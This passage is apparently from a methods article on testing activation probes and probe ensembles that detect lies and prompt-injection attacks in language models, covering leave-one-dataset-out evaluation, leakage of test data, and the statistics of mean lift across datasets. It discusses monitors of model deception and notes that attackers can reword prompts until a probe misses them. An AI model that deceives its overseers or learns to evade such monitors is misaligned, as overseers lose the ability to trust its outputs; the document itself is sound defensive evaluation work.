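| Whole families of datasets | Transfer to a new kind of lie or attack | Features that all the families share |
| A way of producing the text | Transfer from, for example, lies written to order to lies a model tells unprompted | Topics and scenarios common to both |

Examples often come in matched sets, such as an honest and a dishonest answer to the same question. A random split can put one answer in the training data and the other in the test data. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) probes video-language models for whether a video has shown enough to answer a question, and it keeps both members of each matched pair on the same side of the split. Jiao and Anderson do the same with trajectories that share a scenario and a user request. If every example in a dataset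 comes from one template, the examples all form one group, so testing the probe on a new template requires another dataset.

Scores from grouped splits within one dataset can be noisy. Hinduja, Kaur and colleagues (*Beyond the Fold*, 2026) studied detectors of facial muscle movements. They divided the people in one dataset into three groups in four random ways and changed nothing else. On average over the movements, the 95% margin on one test group's score was ±6.5 points for F1 and ±3.4 for AUROC. The 17 published methods they list for this dataset differ by at most 4.1 points, so they consider the ranking unreliable. This comparison may overstate the problem, because published scores average over all the movements and test groups, which cancels some of the noise.

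LODO has no random split to vary. For each dataset Dᵢ in a collection D, it gives one score:

LODOᵢ = Metric(f trained on D without Dᵢ, tested on Dᵢ)

Here f is the probe or ensemble, and the metric can be AUROC, accuracy or a detection rate. Fomin gives this formula and credits the method to research on domain generalisation, which studies how to train on several sources of data, called domains, and do well on an unseen one. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) tested image classifiers this way. In one of its collections, each domain consists of handwritten digits rotated by a different angle. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method is incomplete until it specifies how to choose its settings. By that standard, "average the probes from several layers" is too incomplete to test, because it doesn't specify how to choose the layers.

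Holding out a whole family of datasets is usually a harder test than holding out a single dataset. When Fomin held out whole categories of prompts, overall accuracy fell by a further 2.6 percentage points and pooled AUROC by 2.8 points. But accuracy on LLMail, a collection of attacks hidden in emails, rose by 9.9 percentage points when the other two datasets of hidden attacks were also removed from the training data. The probe had apparently learned something from those datasets that lowered its accuracy on LLMail. A family's average can also hide large differences between its datasets. With single datasets held out, the probe caught more than twice the share of harmful requests in AdvBench that it caught in HarmBench.

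A collection of datasets may cover many topics but contain only lies that researchers requested or wrote themselves. LODO then measures transfer only between datasets of this kind, so lies that the model tells unprompted need a separate test. This matters because the probes in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* tracked the instruction to deceive, which is absent when a model lies unprompted.

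*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) trains ten probes to detect whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Four learn from prompts that resemble either tests or ordinary use, and the other six learn from sentences in a model's own reasoning that mention a test. The paper chooses each probe's layer on data from the original model, then uses the same layer on every benchmark for a modified version of the model.

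A held-out dataset often differs from the training data in several ways at once. In Jiao and Anderson's collection, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B produced the AgentDojo trajectories, five other agents produced those in OpenAgentSafety, and TraceSafe's unsafe trajectories are edited versions of safe ones. The low scores on TraceSafe could therefore come from its unusual hazards, the editing, or both.

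### Choices that can leak the test set

Test data can influence an ensemble even if no member trains on them. Each of these choices can leak information from the held-out dataset:

- Layers. Researchers may keep the layers that score best on the held-out dataset.
- Members. Dropping a probe because it fails on the held-out dataset uses that dataset's labels.
- Weights. The same applies to giving a probe more weight because it does well there.
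- Stacking model. Its type and the strength of its penalty on large weights are settings too, even if the weights themselves come from training data.
- Sign. Reversing a probe because it inverts on the held-out dataset uses that dataset's labels. Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, fix the sign of each of their directions on training examples.
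- Score normalisation. Rescaling each member by the mean and spread of its scores on the held-out dataset changes how much it counts in an average of logits. This requires no labels, but it does require a batch of the new data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz treat learning with unlabelled test data as a different problem, called domain adaptation.
- Threshold. A cut-off chosen on the test data can raise accuracy and F1.
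- Stopping point. This may be the number of members that a search adds or the number of training steps for each probe.

Hazenoot and colleagues measured the effect of the threshold when detecting environmental, social and governance topics in financial texts. Choosing the threshold on the test examples instead of on validation examples raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points on average and 3.8 at most, and F1 by 2.1 points on average and 25.2 at most. The validation and test examples came from the same dataset, so the gain could be larger on a new dataset where the scores have shifted.

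Choices made by hand can also inflate test scores if they are made using the test data. Hazenoot and colleagues put each text inside a prompt that points the model towards the topic. For the linear probes, they compared candidate prompts by cross-validation on all 2,000 sentences for a topic, then reported the main results on the same sentences. The reported scores may therefore be slightly too high.

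Fomin's results can be used to roughly estimate how much the choice of layer can matter. They give the accuracy of single probes on Llama-3.1-8B for seven combinations of layer and token position, with each of 17 datasets held out. The next table shows the results of three rules for choosing a combination, with every dataset weighted equally.

| Rule for choosing the layer and token position | Mean accuracy |
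|---|---|
| For each test dataset, the best combination on that dataset | 85.8% |
| One combination for all, the best on average over all 17 | 81.4% |
| For each test dataset, the best combination on average over the other 16 | about 78% |

Only the last rule chooses a combination without using results on the test dataset. It scores lower than the second rule mostly because of LLMail. The combination with the best average on the other 16 datasets catches 29.1% of LLMail's attacks, whereas the best overall combination catches 84.0%. Someone who had never seen LLMail would have had no reason to avoid the worse combination. The last rule's estimate is still approximate because the probes tested on the other 16 datasets had trained on the held-out dataset. Nested LODO fixes this by refitting those probes without the held-out dataset.

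### Nested LODO step by step

In the pseudocode below, T is the test dataset and V is the dataset that the inner loop holds out.

```
for each dataset T in the collection:
    R = all datasets except T

    for each dataset V in R:
        for each layer L:
            fit a probe for layer L on R without V
            save its scores on V

    using only the saved scores and the labels in R:
        choose layers, members, signs, score normalisation,
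        stacking model, weights, threshold and stopping point

    for each chosen layer L:
        fit a probe for layer L on all of R

    combine these probes according to the choices above
    score T once and record the result
```

With 10 datasets and six single-layer probes, the inner loop needs 10 × 9 × 6 = 540 fits. Refitting all six probes for each test dataset adds 60, for a total of 600. Trying several pooling methods or penalty strengths multiplies the number of inner fits.

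Caching the trained probes can halve the number of inner fits. A probe trained without datasets 3 and 7 is the same whether 3 is the test dataset and 7 the inner one or the reverse. There are only 45 such pairs, so 270 of the 540 inner fits are distinct. The language model needs to process each text only once, because all the probes can reuse its saved activations. Fomin reports that a round of LODO with logistic regression takes minutes.

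The procedure produces ten ensembles, one for each test dataset, and its scores measure the method that built them. To build one ensemble for use, researchers can choose its settings from the scores that the 60 final probes gave to their held-out datasets, then fit probes at the chosen layers on all ten datasets.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out one domain for testing and used three methods for choosing settings. One of these was nested selection, which left out each remaining domain in turn. They trained 45,900 neural networks across all algorithms, datasets and repetitions. In studies of probes, Jiao and Anderson chose their ensembles with a nested procedure, and *Have I Seen Enough?* uses an inner loop over held-out groups to choose the layer and penalty.

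A simpler alternative is to make the choices on held-out examples from the training datasets. *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026) uses grouped cross-validation in this way to choose a layer, pooling method and penalty. This suits a test on the same dataset, but when the goal is transfer, it can select probes that rely on shortcuts. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports that image models with high accuracy on validation data from the training domains often did poorly on the test domain, and suggests that misleading correlations in the validation data are a major cause. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) keeps this kind of validation because it leaks no test data, but expresses doubt that it is the best guide.

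Choosing settings by their scores on held-out datasets still lets one unusual dataset decide the choice when there are few datasets. With ten, each choice rests on only nine inner scores. The inner probes also train on eight datasets while the final ones train on nine, so the best setting may differ slightly between them. Comparing a few well-motivated settings in the inner loop is therefore more sensible than comparing hundreds.

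### Learning stacking weights from held-out datasets

A stacking model must be fitted to scores from probes that did not train on the examples being scored. Otherwise, it will give the most weight to whichever probe fitted its training examples most closely. Hazenoot and colleagues stack 31 to 59 single-layer probes, depending on the language model. They divide the training data at random into five parts, score each part with probes trained on the other four, and fit a logistic regression to those scores.

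The random parts all come from the same dataset, so the weights reflect how reliable each layer is on that dataset. For transfer, each part should be a whole dataset. The rest of the procedure can stay the same.

A variation on the earlier two-member example shows the difference. In the original example, a shortcut gave member A a signal of 1.5 on familiar data and −0.3 on the new dataset. Member B had a signal of 0.5 on both, and weights learned from familiar data favoured A by 3 to 1.

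Suppose there are three training datasets of equal size and the inner loop holds out each in turn. A's shortcut predicts the correct label on one dataset and tends to predict the wrong label on the other two, so its signals are 0.9, −0.3 and −0.3, with a mean of 0.1. B's signal is 0.5 on all three. The variance of A's scores within a class rises from 1 to 1.32 because its signal changes between datasets, while B's stays at 1. If each member's weight is its mean signal divided by its variance, A gets a weight of 0.1/1.32, or about 0.08, and B gets 0.5.

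| Source of the weights | AUROC on familiar data | AUROC on the new dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | 0.987 | 0.429 |
| Plain average | 0.977 | 0.579 |
| Held-out datasets | 0.845 | 0.737 |

The ensemble with weights learned from held-out datasets scores 14 points lower on familiar data than the ensemble with random-split weights, but 31 points higher on the new dataset. Choosing between them by their scores on familiar data would therefore select the ensemble that does worse on the new dataset.

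This correction works only because A failed on some of the training datasets. If lies were longer than honest answers in all three, A would do well in every inner test and keep its large weight. With only three datasets, the mean signals are also very uncertain, so a plain average may be safer than learned weights.

The inner probes and the final probes train on different data, so their scores can also differ in level and spread. Rescaling each probe's scores by their mean and spread on that probe's own training data adjusts for this without using the held-out dataset.

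### Duplicates and datasets from one source

Two datasets with different names can contain the same text. Fomin found the duplicates in his benchmark by comparing activations and text embeddings, which are vectors that represent a text's meaning. Researchers who find a match should remove the copy from the training data and leave the test dataset unchanged, so that every method is tested on the same data. They should also check for duplicates in the inner loop, where one can make a weak member look good.

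Datasets can also share a source without sharing examples, as do Gandalf and Mosscap, which Fomin merged. If they had been kept separate, training on about 10,000 Mosscap prompts and testing on Gandalf's 114 would have been a test on familiar instructions. The two insider-trading datasets in the running example should also count as one, because the confirmation follows from the trader's earlier report.

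A shared production process is harder to notice. Jiao and Anderson compare their probes with AgentDoG, a language model trained to judge agent trajectories. They point out that the ATBench benchmark came from the same process that generated AgentDoG's training data. AgentDoG's score on ATBench may therefore overstate how well it would do on trajectories from elsewhere. As a check, Fomin suggests training a classifier to tell the datasets apart. Datasets it often confuses are candidates for merging, although datasets it separates easily can still share a source.

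### Datasets that contain only one class

LODO gives no AUROC for a dataset that contains only attacks. An alternative is to report the share of attacks that score above a threshold fixed in advance. David and colleagues use a probability of 0.5, which requires no information from the held-out dataset. The false alarm rate then has to be measured on other datasets.

Another solution, for datasets that contain only attacks, is to use benign prompts from elsewhere. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) ranks the attacks in each dataset against one shared pool of benign prompts. This gives an AUROC for nine datasets, although only four of them contain both classes.

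How the test set is built can affect the conclusion. David and Fomin tested adding an instruction after each prompt to read the message carefully. With Qwen3.5-9B, this raised the mean AUROC by 2.4 points on the four datasets with both classes, but by only 0.8 points on the nine datasets with the shared pool. They consider the larger gain spurious because four datasets are too few.

The shared pool has the same weakness as Fomin's pooled AUROC, because scores can be higher or lower overall from one round to the next. David and Fomin therefore base their conclusions on differences between methods rather than on absolute AUROCs. Researchers could avoid the problem by holding out one attack dataset and one benign dataset together, so that the same probe scores both. But the two datasets would still differ in topic and format, which could make the attacks easier or harder to detect.

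### Looking at the held-out data more than once

Every time researchers see a held-out score and then change the ensemble, the held-out dataset becomes more like validation data. Suppose 20 ensembles are equally good and the mean score of each has an independent error with a standard deviation of one point. The one with the highest score will appear about 1.9 points better than it is, which is more than the 0.7 points Jiao and Anderson's ensemble gained on held-out benchmarks with Qwen. In practice, the overestimate would be smaller because all the ensembles are tested on the same examples, so their errors would be correlated.

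When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz deliberately use the test domain to choose settings, they allow only 20 evaluations on it. They label the results "oracle" and do not accept them as a valid benchmark. They also suggest adding random noise to each reported score, a technique from differential privacy that makes it safer to reuse a validation set.

Nested LODO doesn't prevent this by itself, because researchers can run the whole procedure and redesign the ensemble if they dislike the result. The safest routine is to develop the ensemble on most of the datasets and set aside one or two that nobody uses until the design is final. For EleutherAI's lie detectors, only the competition's private test set can serve as this held-out data.

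### What LODO does not measure

LODO cannot show how a probe will perform on data unlike anything in the collection. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that choosing settings by LODO assumes the training and test domains are drawn from one larger distribution of domains. Public datasets are not random samples of the text a monitor will process in deployment. Fomin warns that LODO understates the performance loss in deployment when the datasets share a methodology, and can overstate or understate it when they do not resemble real traffic.

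David and Fomin's 13 benchmarks all contain chat-style prompts, and they regard any extension to long conversations, records of tool use, tables or code as conjecture. A team that wants to monitor an AI agent should therefore include several agent datasets in its collection and hold them all out together to test how the probes perform on an unfamiliar format.

LODO also does not measure resistance to an attacker who studies the probe. People who build a public dataset don't know which probe it will test, whereas an attacker can keep rewording a prompt until the probe misses it. LLMail comes from a challenge in which attackers adapted to defences, but none were trying to evade Fomin's probe. Fomin therefore recommends combining LODO with adversarial tests, in which people or programs search for inputs that the probe gets wrong.

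## What does a mean lift across held-out datasets show?

A mean lift is an ensemble's average improvement over a baseline across the held-out datasets tested. When there are few datasets, one or two large gains can make the mean positive even if the ensemble matches or does worse than the baseline on most of them. To interpret a mean lift, readers also need to know the baseline and the lift on each dataset.

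Suppose a team averages six single-layer probes for lies and tests the ensemble by nested LODO on eight datasets. The baseline is a single-layer probe whose layer the inner loop chose. The ensemble's lifts, in points of AUROC, are:

+12, +9, +1, +1, 0, −1, −2, −4

The mean lift is +2.0 points and the median is +0.5. Two datasets contribute 21 points and the other six together lose 5, so without the top two the mean is −0.8. The ensemble did no better than the single probe on half of the datasets, even though the team could truthfully report an average gain of two points on unseen datasets.

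### Lift over what?

The size of a lift depends on the baseline. The next table gives invented scores for the dataset with the +12 lift, where the ensemble has an AUROC of 0.82.

| Baseline | AUROC | Lift of the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the six members' scores | 0.73 | +9 |
| One layer, chosen without the test dataset | 0.70 | +12 |
| Six resampled probes from that layer, averaged | 0.71 | +11 |
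| One probe on all six layers joined | 0.80 | +2 |
| Best layer on the test dataset | 0.86 | −4 |

The first four baselines are fair because none of them requires labels from the test dataset, but they answer different questions.

- The average member stands for a layer picked at random.
- The layer chosen without test data is the probe the team would otherwise use, so this baseline matters most for deciding whether to use the ensemble.
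- The ensemble from one layer has the same number of members but no variety of layers. If it did as well as the six-layer ensemble, the gain would come from averaging out the effects of resampling.
- The joined probe has access to the same six layers. In this example it achieves 10 of the 12 points by itself, so most of the gain comes from using more layers and only 2 points from training the probes separately and averaging them.

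A lift can come from a weak baseline. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, using the best layer instead of the last one lowered the probe's error by 0.018 to 0.085 at 100,000 training labels. A team that compares its ensemble with a last-layer probe may therefore find a gain just because the ensemble includes better layers.

The best layer on the test dataset is only a reference point, because no one can choose it before seeing the labels. The ensemble scores below it here, but that does not make the ensemble a bad choice. The gap shows how much a perfect choice of layer would improve on the ensemble.

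This kind of selection matters less when all the data come from one source. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) probed 12 layers per model and compared the highest test accuracy with the accuracy of a layer chosen on other parts of the same task. The highest accuracy exceeded the chosen layer's by 0.1 to 1.9 percentage points, depending on the task. In Fomin's results, where each test covers a whole new dataset, the corresponding gap was nearly eight percentage points.

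### Does the ensemble improve an existing pool of probes?

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) designed a test of whether adding a new probe to an existing pool helps, which they call the "quiver of arrows". The existing pool consists of five standard methods, including logistic regression and small neural networks. The new probes use features from sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a much longer vector with few non-zero entries.

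For each of 113 datasets, they choose the method with the highest AUROC on validation data and record its AUROC on test data. They then add the new probes to the pool and repeat the choice:

gain = test AUROC of the choice from the larger pool − test AUROC of the choice from the original pool

The gain on a dataset is zero when the procedure doesn't choose a new probe. With plenty of balanced training data, the procedure chose a new probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. A new probe can score best on validation data by luck, and Kantamneni and colleagues point out that adding many new probes makes this more likely.

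The test by Kantamneni and colleagues selects one method rather than averaging several, but an ensemble can be one of the candidates. They did not use the test for shifted datasets because their validation examples no longer represented the test examples. Using it there requires different validation data, which nested LODO can provide because its inner scores come from datasets that the probes have not seen.

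In the worked example, suppose the inner loop selects the ensemble in the rounds with lifts of +9, +1, −2 and −4, and the single probe in the other four. Adding the ensemble to the pool then gains (9 + 1 − 2 − 4)/8 = 0.5 points on average, a quarter of the mean lift. The +12 lift contributes nothing to this gain because the team would have used the single probe on that dataset.

Kantamneni and colleagues also show that a new method's advantage can shrink against a stronger baseline. When the new probes could use every token and the baselines only the last one, the new probes won on 19.6% of datasets. The share fell to 8.7% after the researchers added an attention probe to the baselines and used validation data to choose how each side pooled its tokens. A fair test of an ensemble likewise requires tuning the single probe just as carefully.

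### Why the dataset is the sampling unit

A mean lift is uncertain because each dataset has a limited number of examples and the collection has a limited number of datasets. Suppose the limited number of examples gives each of the eight lifts a standard error of one point. If we ignore the uncertainty from having only eight datasets, the 95% interval for the mean is +1.3 to +2.7, which looks like solid evidence for the ensemble.

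That interval describes what would happen with new examples from the same eight datasets. A team that wants to use the ensemble on other text needs to know what would happen with other datasets. More examples per dataset would hardly help, because the lifts have a standard deviation of 5.6 points between datasets, and measuring each lift perfectly would only reduce this to 5.5.

In *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, Demšar (2006) makes the same point about classifiers in general, that the sample size is the number of datasets, however many examples each contains. Repeating the training and testing on one dataset can make its score more reliable but does not increase the sample size.

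Published intervals often leave out the variation between datasets. Fomin's pooled AUROC of 0.912 has a narrow 95% interval, 0.911 to 0.915, because it is computed from 105,034 prompts, but accuracy on the held-out datasets ranged from 42.8% to 99.6%. The intervals in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* come from resampling three random seeds, so they reflect the randomness of training rather than differences between datasets.

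Jiao and Anderson's intervals account only for the sampling of trajectories. Intervals calculated from the six benchmark lifts are much wider: −4.2 to +5.6 for Qwen's mean of +0.7, and about −3 to +11 for Llama's mean of +3.9. Six benchmarks are too few to show that Llama would also have a positive mean lift on other benchmarks.

Computing a lift for each dataset before averaging is still worthwhile. Scores vary so much between datasets (the standard deviation was 16 points for the linear probe in *Latent Undertow*) that comparing two separate averages could easily miss a two-point gain. Subtracting the baseline's score on the same dataset removes the differences in difficulty that affect both scores.

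### An interval for the mean and an interval for the next dataset

With n datasets, a mean lift m and a standard deviation s between datasets, the two usual 95% intervals are:

for the mean: m ± t × s/√n

for one new dataset: m ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

The multiplier t depends on the number of datasets and is 2.36 for eight. In the worked example, the interval for the mean lift is −2.6 to +6.6, and the interval for the lift on one new dataset is −11.9 to +15.9. The data are therefore compatible with an ensemble that gains nothing on average, and they give very little information about the lift on a new dataset.

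Only the interval for the mean shrinks towards zero width as the number of datasets grows. If the mean and standard deviation stayed the same, about 33 datasets would be enough for it to exclude zero. Even with a thousand datasets, the interval for a new dataset would still run from about −9 to +13, because it includes real differences between datasets. A good mean therefore helps a team that monitors many kinds of text, but a team that monitors only one kind could see a lift anywhere in that wider range.

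Both intervals assume that the datasets are a random sample of the text the ensemble will be used on. Collections of public datasets are not a random sample of that text, and no formula corrects for the difference.

They also assume that the lifts are independent. Two datasets from one source tend to have similar lifts, so they provide less information than two unrelated ones. LODO adds a weaker dependence between lifts, because any two of the eight ensembles share six training datasets.

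The third assumption is that the lifts follow a normal distribution. This matters less for estimating the mean as the number of datasets grows. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) attributes many of the problems with such methods to comparisons on twenty or fewer datasets, and considers the problems minimal with more than 30. But the shape of the distribution still matters for predicting the lift on a single new dataset, however many datasets have been tested.

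The eight lifts do not look normally distributed, since six are near zero and two are far above it. The interval for a new dataset assumes a normal distribution, which is why it extends down to −11.9 although the worst observed lift is −4. The observed range can serve as an interval without that assumption. If the next dataset comes from the same population as the eight, the chance that its lift falls outside −4 to +12 is two in nine, or 22%. For the observed range to be a 95% interval, we would need 39 datasets.

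### Sign test and Wilcoxon test

The sign test uses only the number of wins and losses. If the ensemble and the baseline were equally good, each would win on about half of the datasets. In the worked example, the ensemble wins on four datasets, loses on three and ties on one. Demšar splits ties evenly between the two methods and drops one if their number is odd, which leaves four wins out of seven. The two-sided p-value is 1.0, so the count gives no evidence of a difference.

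Five datasets are too few for this test to reach the usual threshold of 0.05. Even if the ensemble wins on all five, the p-value is 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625. With six wins out of six, it is 0.031. Demšar's table of critical values lists five wins out of five as significant at 0.05, apparently because it relies on an approximation.

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test also takes account of the size of the lifts. It works in four steps:

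1. Remove the lift of zero, which leaves seven.
2. Rank the others by size, ignoring their signs. The three lifts of one point share rank 2, −2 gets rank 4, −4 gets 5, +9 gets 6 and +12 gets 7.
3. Add up the ranks of the gains (7 + 6 + 2 + 2 = 17) and of the losses (2 + 4 + 5 = 11).
4. Compare the smaller sum, 11, with the critical value, which is 2 for seven lifts.

The p-value is about 0.70. The three tied ranks come from rounding the lifts to whole points. Demšar advises against rounding before the test because ties weaken it.

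The interval for the mean is based on the t-test. Demšar recommends the Wilcoxon test instead, because it doesn't require a normal distribution and outliers affect it less. He also doubts that averaging scores over unrelated problems is meaningful, but makes an exception for related problems, which would include a collection of lie-detection datasets.

*Time for a change* (2016), a tutorial on comparing classifiers, lists independent lifts and a symmetric distribution among the Wilcoxon test's assumptions. The eight lifts are clearly asymmetric. The test also gives a loss of 5 points and a loss of 40 points the same weight if they have the same rank, although a 40-point loss could make a monitor useless.

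Neither test measures whether a gain is large enough to matter. An ensemble that gains 0.1 points on all eight datasets has a p-value of 0.008 in both tests, while the ensemble in the example gains 12 points on one dataset and is far from significant. A large p-value from eight datasets also does not show that the ensemble has no effect, because the tests can detect only a very consistent effect with so few datasets.

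### Several models on the same datasets

Researchers often repeat a test with several language models, which produces more lifts without adding datasets. Suppose the team in the example uses four models and finds the same eight lifts with each. If the team treats the 32 lifts as independent, the 95% interval for the mean is +0.1 to +3.9, which now excludes zero. But the repeated results give the team no new information about the lift on a new dataset.

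A simple remedy is to average the lifts over the models for each dataset, then calculate the interval from the eight averages. Here that restores the interval of −2.6 to +6.6. It also helps to report each model separately, because a dataset's lift can depend heavily on the model. In Jiao and Anderson's held-out tests, the lifts with Qwen and Llama had a correlation of only about −0.1. Six benchmarks are too few to establish that the two are unrelated, but in these tests a large lift with one model did not predict a large lift with the other.

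Layers, seeds and pooling methods raise the same problem. Demšar knew of no test that could properly use repeated runs with overlapping training data, so he used such runs to get a more reliable score for each dataset.

### Saturated datasets and relative percentages

On some datasets there is almost no room for a lift because the baseline AUROC is already near 1. For example, *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* reports that single-layer probes have an AUROC above 0.996 at every layer beyond 30% of the model's depth, for all four sizes of Google's Gemma 3. An ensemble could improve on these probes by less than 0.004.

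Including saturated datasets lowers the mean lift and makes it look more precise. If the team in the example adds eight saturated datasets with a lift of zero, the mean falls from +2.0 to +1.0 and the interval narrows to −1.1 to +3.1. The ensemble is still as useful on the original eight datasets, and the interval is narrower only because scores on the new ones had little room to change. Reporting the baseline's score beside each lift shows readers which datasets are saturated.

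Points can also understate an improvement near the top of the scale. A half-point rise from 0.990 to 0.995 halves the gap to a perfect score, while the same rise from 0.700 closes less than 2% of the gap.

Relative percentages have a worse problem, because a weak baseline inflates them. *Linear Probe Accuracy Scales with Model Size and Benefits from Multi-Layer Ensembling* reports that combining layers improved AUROC by 78% on Harm-Pressure Knowledge, a dataset from the lie-detection collection Liars' Bench. Wizwand's *Deception Detection on Liars' Bench Harm-Pressure Knowledge (test)* lists 0.51, about chance, for a single probe at layer 28 and 0.91 for a stacked ensemble of five layers, a gain of 40 points.

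A gain of 40 points is very large, but it counts as transfer only if layer 28 and the stacking weights were chosen using other datasets. The gain could also be smaller when measured against a better layer. Over a baseline of 0.60, the same 40 points would be a gain of 67%, but such percentages have no natural meaning because guessing already scores 0.5.

### Per-dataset AUROC and pooled AUROC

A per-dataset AUROC compares lies with honest statements from the same dataset. A pooled AUROC combines the scores from all the datasets, so it also compares a lie from one dataset with an honest statement from another. Either AUROC can be higher than the other.

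Suppose a probe scores two lies at 3 and 2 and two honest statements at 1 and 0 in one dataset. In a second dataset, it scores two lies at −2 and −3 and two honest statements at −4 and −5. The AUROC is 1 on each dataset but 0.75 when the scores are pooled, because the honest statements in the first dataset score higher than the lies in the second.

Suppose two datasets are the same size, and 90% of the statements in the first are lies, compared with 10% in the second. A probe that detects only which dataset a statement comes from, and scores every statement in the first above every statement in the second, has an AUROC of 0.5 on each dataset but 0.90 on the two pooled.

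An ensemble can therefore have a pooled lift without ranking the statements within any dataset better. For example, averaging six probes can even out differences in score levels between LODO rounds. That would help a monitor with one fixed threshold, but it wouldn't mean the ensemble is better at telling lies from honest statements within a new dataset.

Fomin's LODO results show how much the summaries can differ on real data. He compared the linear probe with a small neural network, both using the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The next table gives the network's results minus the linear probe's.

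| Summary | Network minus linear probe |
|---|---|
| Datasets won, tied and lost, by accuracy | 11, 2 and 4 |
| Median difference in accuracy | +0.7 percentage points |
| Mean difference in accuracy, datasets weighted equally | −0.9 percentage points |
| Mean difference in accuracy, prompts weighted equally | −1.7 percentage points |
| Difference in pooled AUROC | −7.1 points |

The network was more accurate than the linear probe on most datasets, but it did worse by 25.6 percentage points on LLMail and by 10.2 on another collection of attacks. The pooled AUROC strongly favours the linear probe. The two comparisons disagree partly because accuracy is measured at a fixed threshold and AUROC uses no threshold.

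The equally weighted mean of the per-dataset AUROCs is usually better than the pooled AUROC for supporting a claim about transfer. The pooled AUROC is a useful addition when the monitor will apply one threshold to mixed traffic, provided the mix of pooled data resembles that traffic.

### Comparing the lift on familiar and held-out data

To find out whether a gain transfers, the team also needs to measure the lift on familiar data, using the same ensemble method, baseline and metric. It can train on all eight datasets, test on new examples from each, and compare each dataset's lift with the lift when that dataset was held out.

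| | | | | | | | | | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar lift | +5 | +5 | +4 | +4 | +3 | +3 | +4 | +4 | +4.0 |
| Held-out lift | +12 | +9 | +1 | +1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −4 | +2.0 |
| Difference | +7 | +4 | −3 | −3 | −3 | −4 | −6 | −8 | −2.0 |

The 95% interval for the mean difference runs from −6.2 to +2.2, so the data do not establish that the gain shrinks on held-out datasets, let alone that half of it transfers. The gain does become much less predictable, with lifts spread over 16 points on held-out data, while every lift on familiar data lies between +3 and +5.

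The same caution applies to the drop in Jiao and Anderson's mean lift with Qwen, because the interval for the held-out mean includes 4.7 points, the lift on familiar data. Comparing the two lifts on each benchmark could give a clearer answer if benchmarks with large lifts on familiar data also tend to have large lifts on held-out data.

Equal lifts in AUROC points do not always mean equal improvement. In the earlier model with signal and noise, averaging six probes gained 7.4 points both on familiar data and on data with half the signal. But the gap between the scores of lies and honest statements, measured in units of noise, grew only half as much on the data with half the signal. A team comparing lifts at very different baseline scores can convert each AUROC with Φ⁻¹ before subtracting.

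### A published mean of 0.108

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, previously titled *Building Better Deception Probes*, reports a mean AUROC improvement of 0.108 across ten deception datasets. This figure is easy to mistake for the gain a monitor would achieve on new data.

Each probe in the study learns from simple factual statements that follow either an honest or a dishonest instruction. The baseline uses a general instruction to be honest or deceptive. Sixteen others use instructions aimed at particular kinds of deception, such as evasion, forgery or white lies. All read layer 20 of Google's Gemma 2 9B.

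For each of the ten datasets, the researchers ran all the targeted probes and used the dataset's own labels to pick the best one to report. They call this a "post-hoc oracle" analysis. The mean rises from 0.689 to 0.797, but this is a reference line, like the score of the best layer on the test dataset. The analysis also doesn't involve an ensemble, since only one probe scores each dataset.

On each of the ten datasets, the best of the sixteen targeted probes beat the baseline. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because taking the best of sixteen gives a large advantage. If all seventeen probes were equally good and differed only by chance, the best of the sixteen would beat the baseline on a given dataset with probability 16/17, and on all ten independent datasets 55% of the time.

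However, the differences between the probes are not all due to chance. The researchers split each dataset in half at random, chose the best probe on one half and checked its rank on the other. It ranked first again in 45% of cases, compared with the 6% expected by chance. A team with labelled examples from a dataset can therefore often find a probe that suits that dataset. Both halves come from the same dataset, so the test does not show that the choice would transfer to a new one.

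The mean improvement was 0.032 for a probe chosen once and used on every dataset. The researchers chose it using 50 labelled examples from each of three of the ten datasets, so only the other seven are held-out by the definition used here. One of the three, a set of fictional scenarios called AI Liar, has 54 examples. If those include the 50 used to choose the probe, its score on AI Liar was calculated from only four examples.

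The ten gains also vary widely. On one dataset, the AUROC rose from 0.984 to 0.985. On the "known facts" part of the MASK honesty benchmark, it rose from 0.374 to 0.697. That gain is 30% of the total across the ten datasets, and the other nine average 0.084. Reversing the baseline's scores on "known facts" would alone raise the AUROC to 0.626, so most of the gain there comes from correcting a reversed ranking. Five of the datasets come from MASK, so the ten amount to fewer than ten independent tests.

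The paper also gives the improvement as 20.5%. Dividing 0.108 by the baseline mean of 0.689 gives 15.7%, so the higher figure appears to be the average of the ten separate percentages, including 86.3% for "known facts". The conference's lay summary of *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* reports that the method improved accuracy by 20% on average but omits that the probe was chosen using the test labels.

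Better evidence for targeted probes comes from a test in which the researchers decided in advance which probe matched each dataset. They generated one dataset for each of the sixteen kinds of deception and tested every probe on all of them. The matching probe beat the baseline on 12 of the 16 datasets and was among the top three probes on 8, against 3 expected by chance. But the two-sided sign-test p-value for the 12 wins is 0.077, and the datasets were all generated the same way. The result suggests that matching helps when someone knows which kind of deception to expect.

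The 0.108 therefore estimates the gain from a perfect choice among sixteen probes on these ten datasets. The study did not test an ensemble, which would need to achieve some of that gain without the labels.

### What to report

The final table lists what a reader needs to judge a mean lift, with the values from the worked example.

| Item | Worked example |
|---|---|
| Baseline and how the team chose it | One layer, chosen by nested LODO |
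| Number of datasets | 8, all from different sources |
| Lift on each dataset, in points of AUROC | +12, +9, +1, +1, 0, −1, −2, −4 |
| Mean and median | +2.0 and +0.5 |
| Standard deviation between datasets | 5.6 |
| 95% interval for the mean | −2.6 to +6.6 |
| 95% interval for one new dataset | −11.9 to +15.9 |
| Wins, ties and losses | 4, 1 and 3 |
| Mean without the two largest lifts | −0.8 |
| Mean lift on familiar data | +4.0 |

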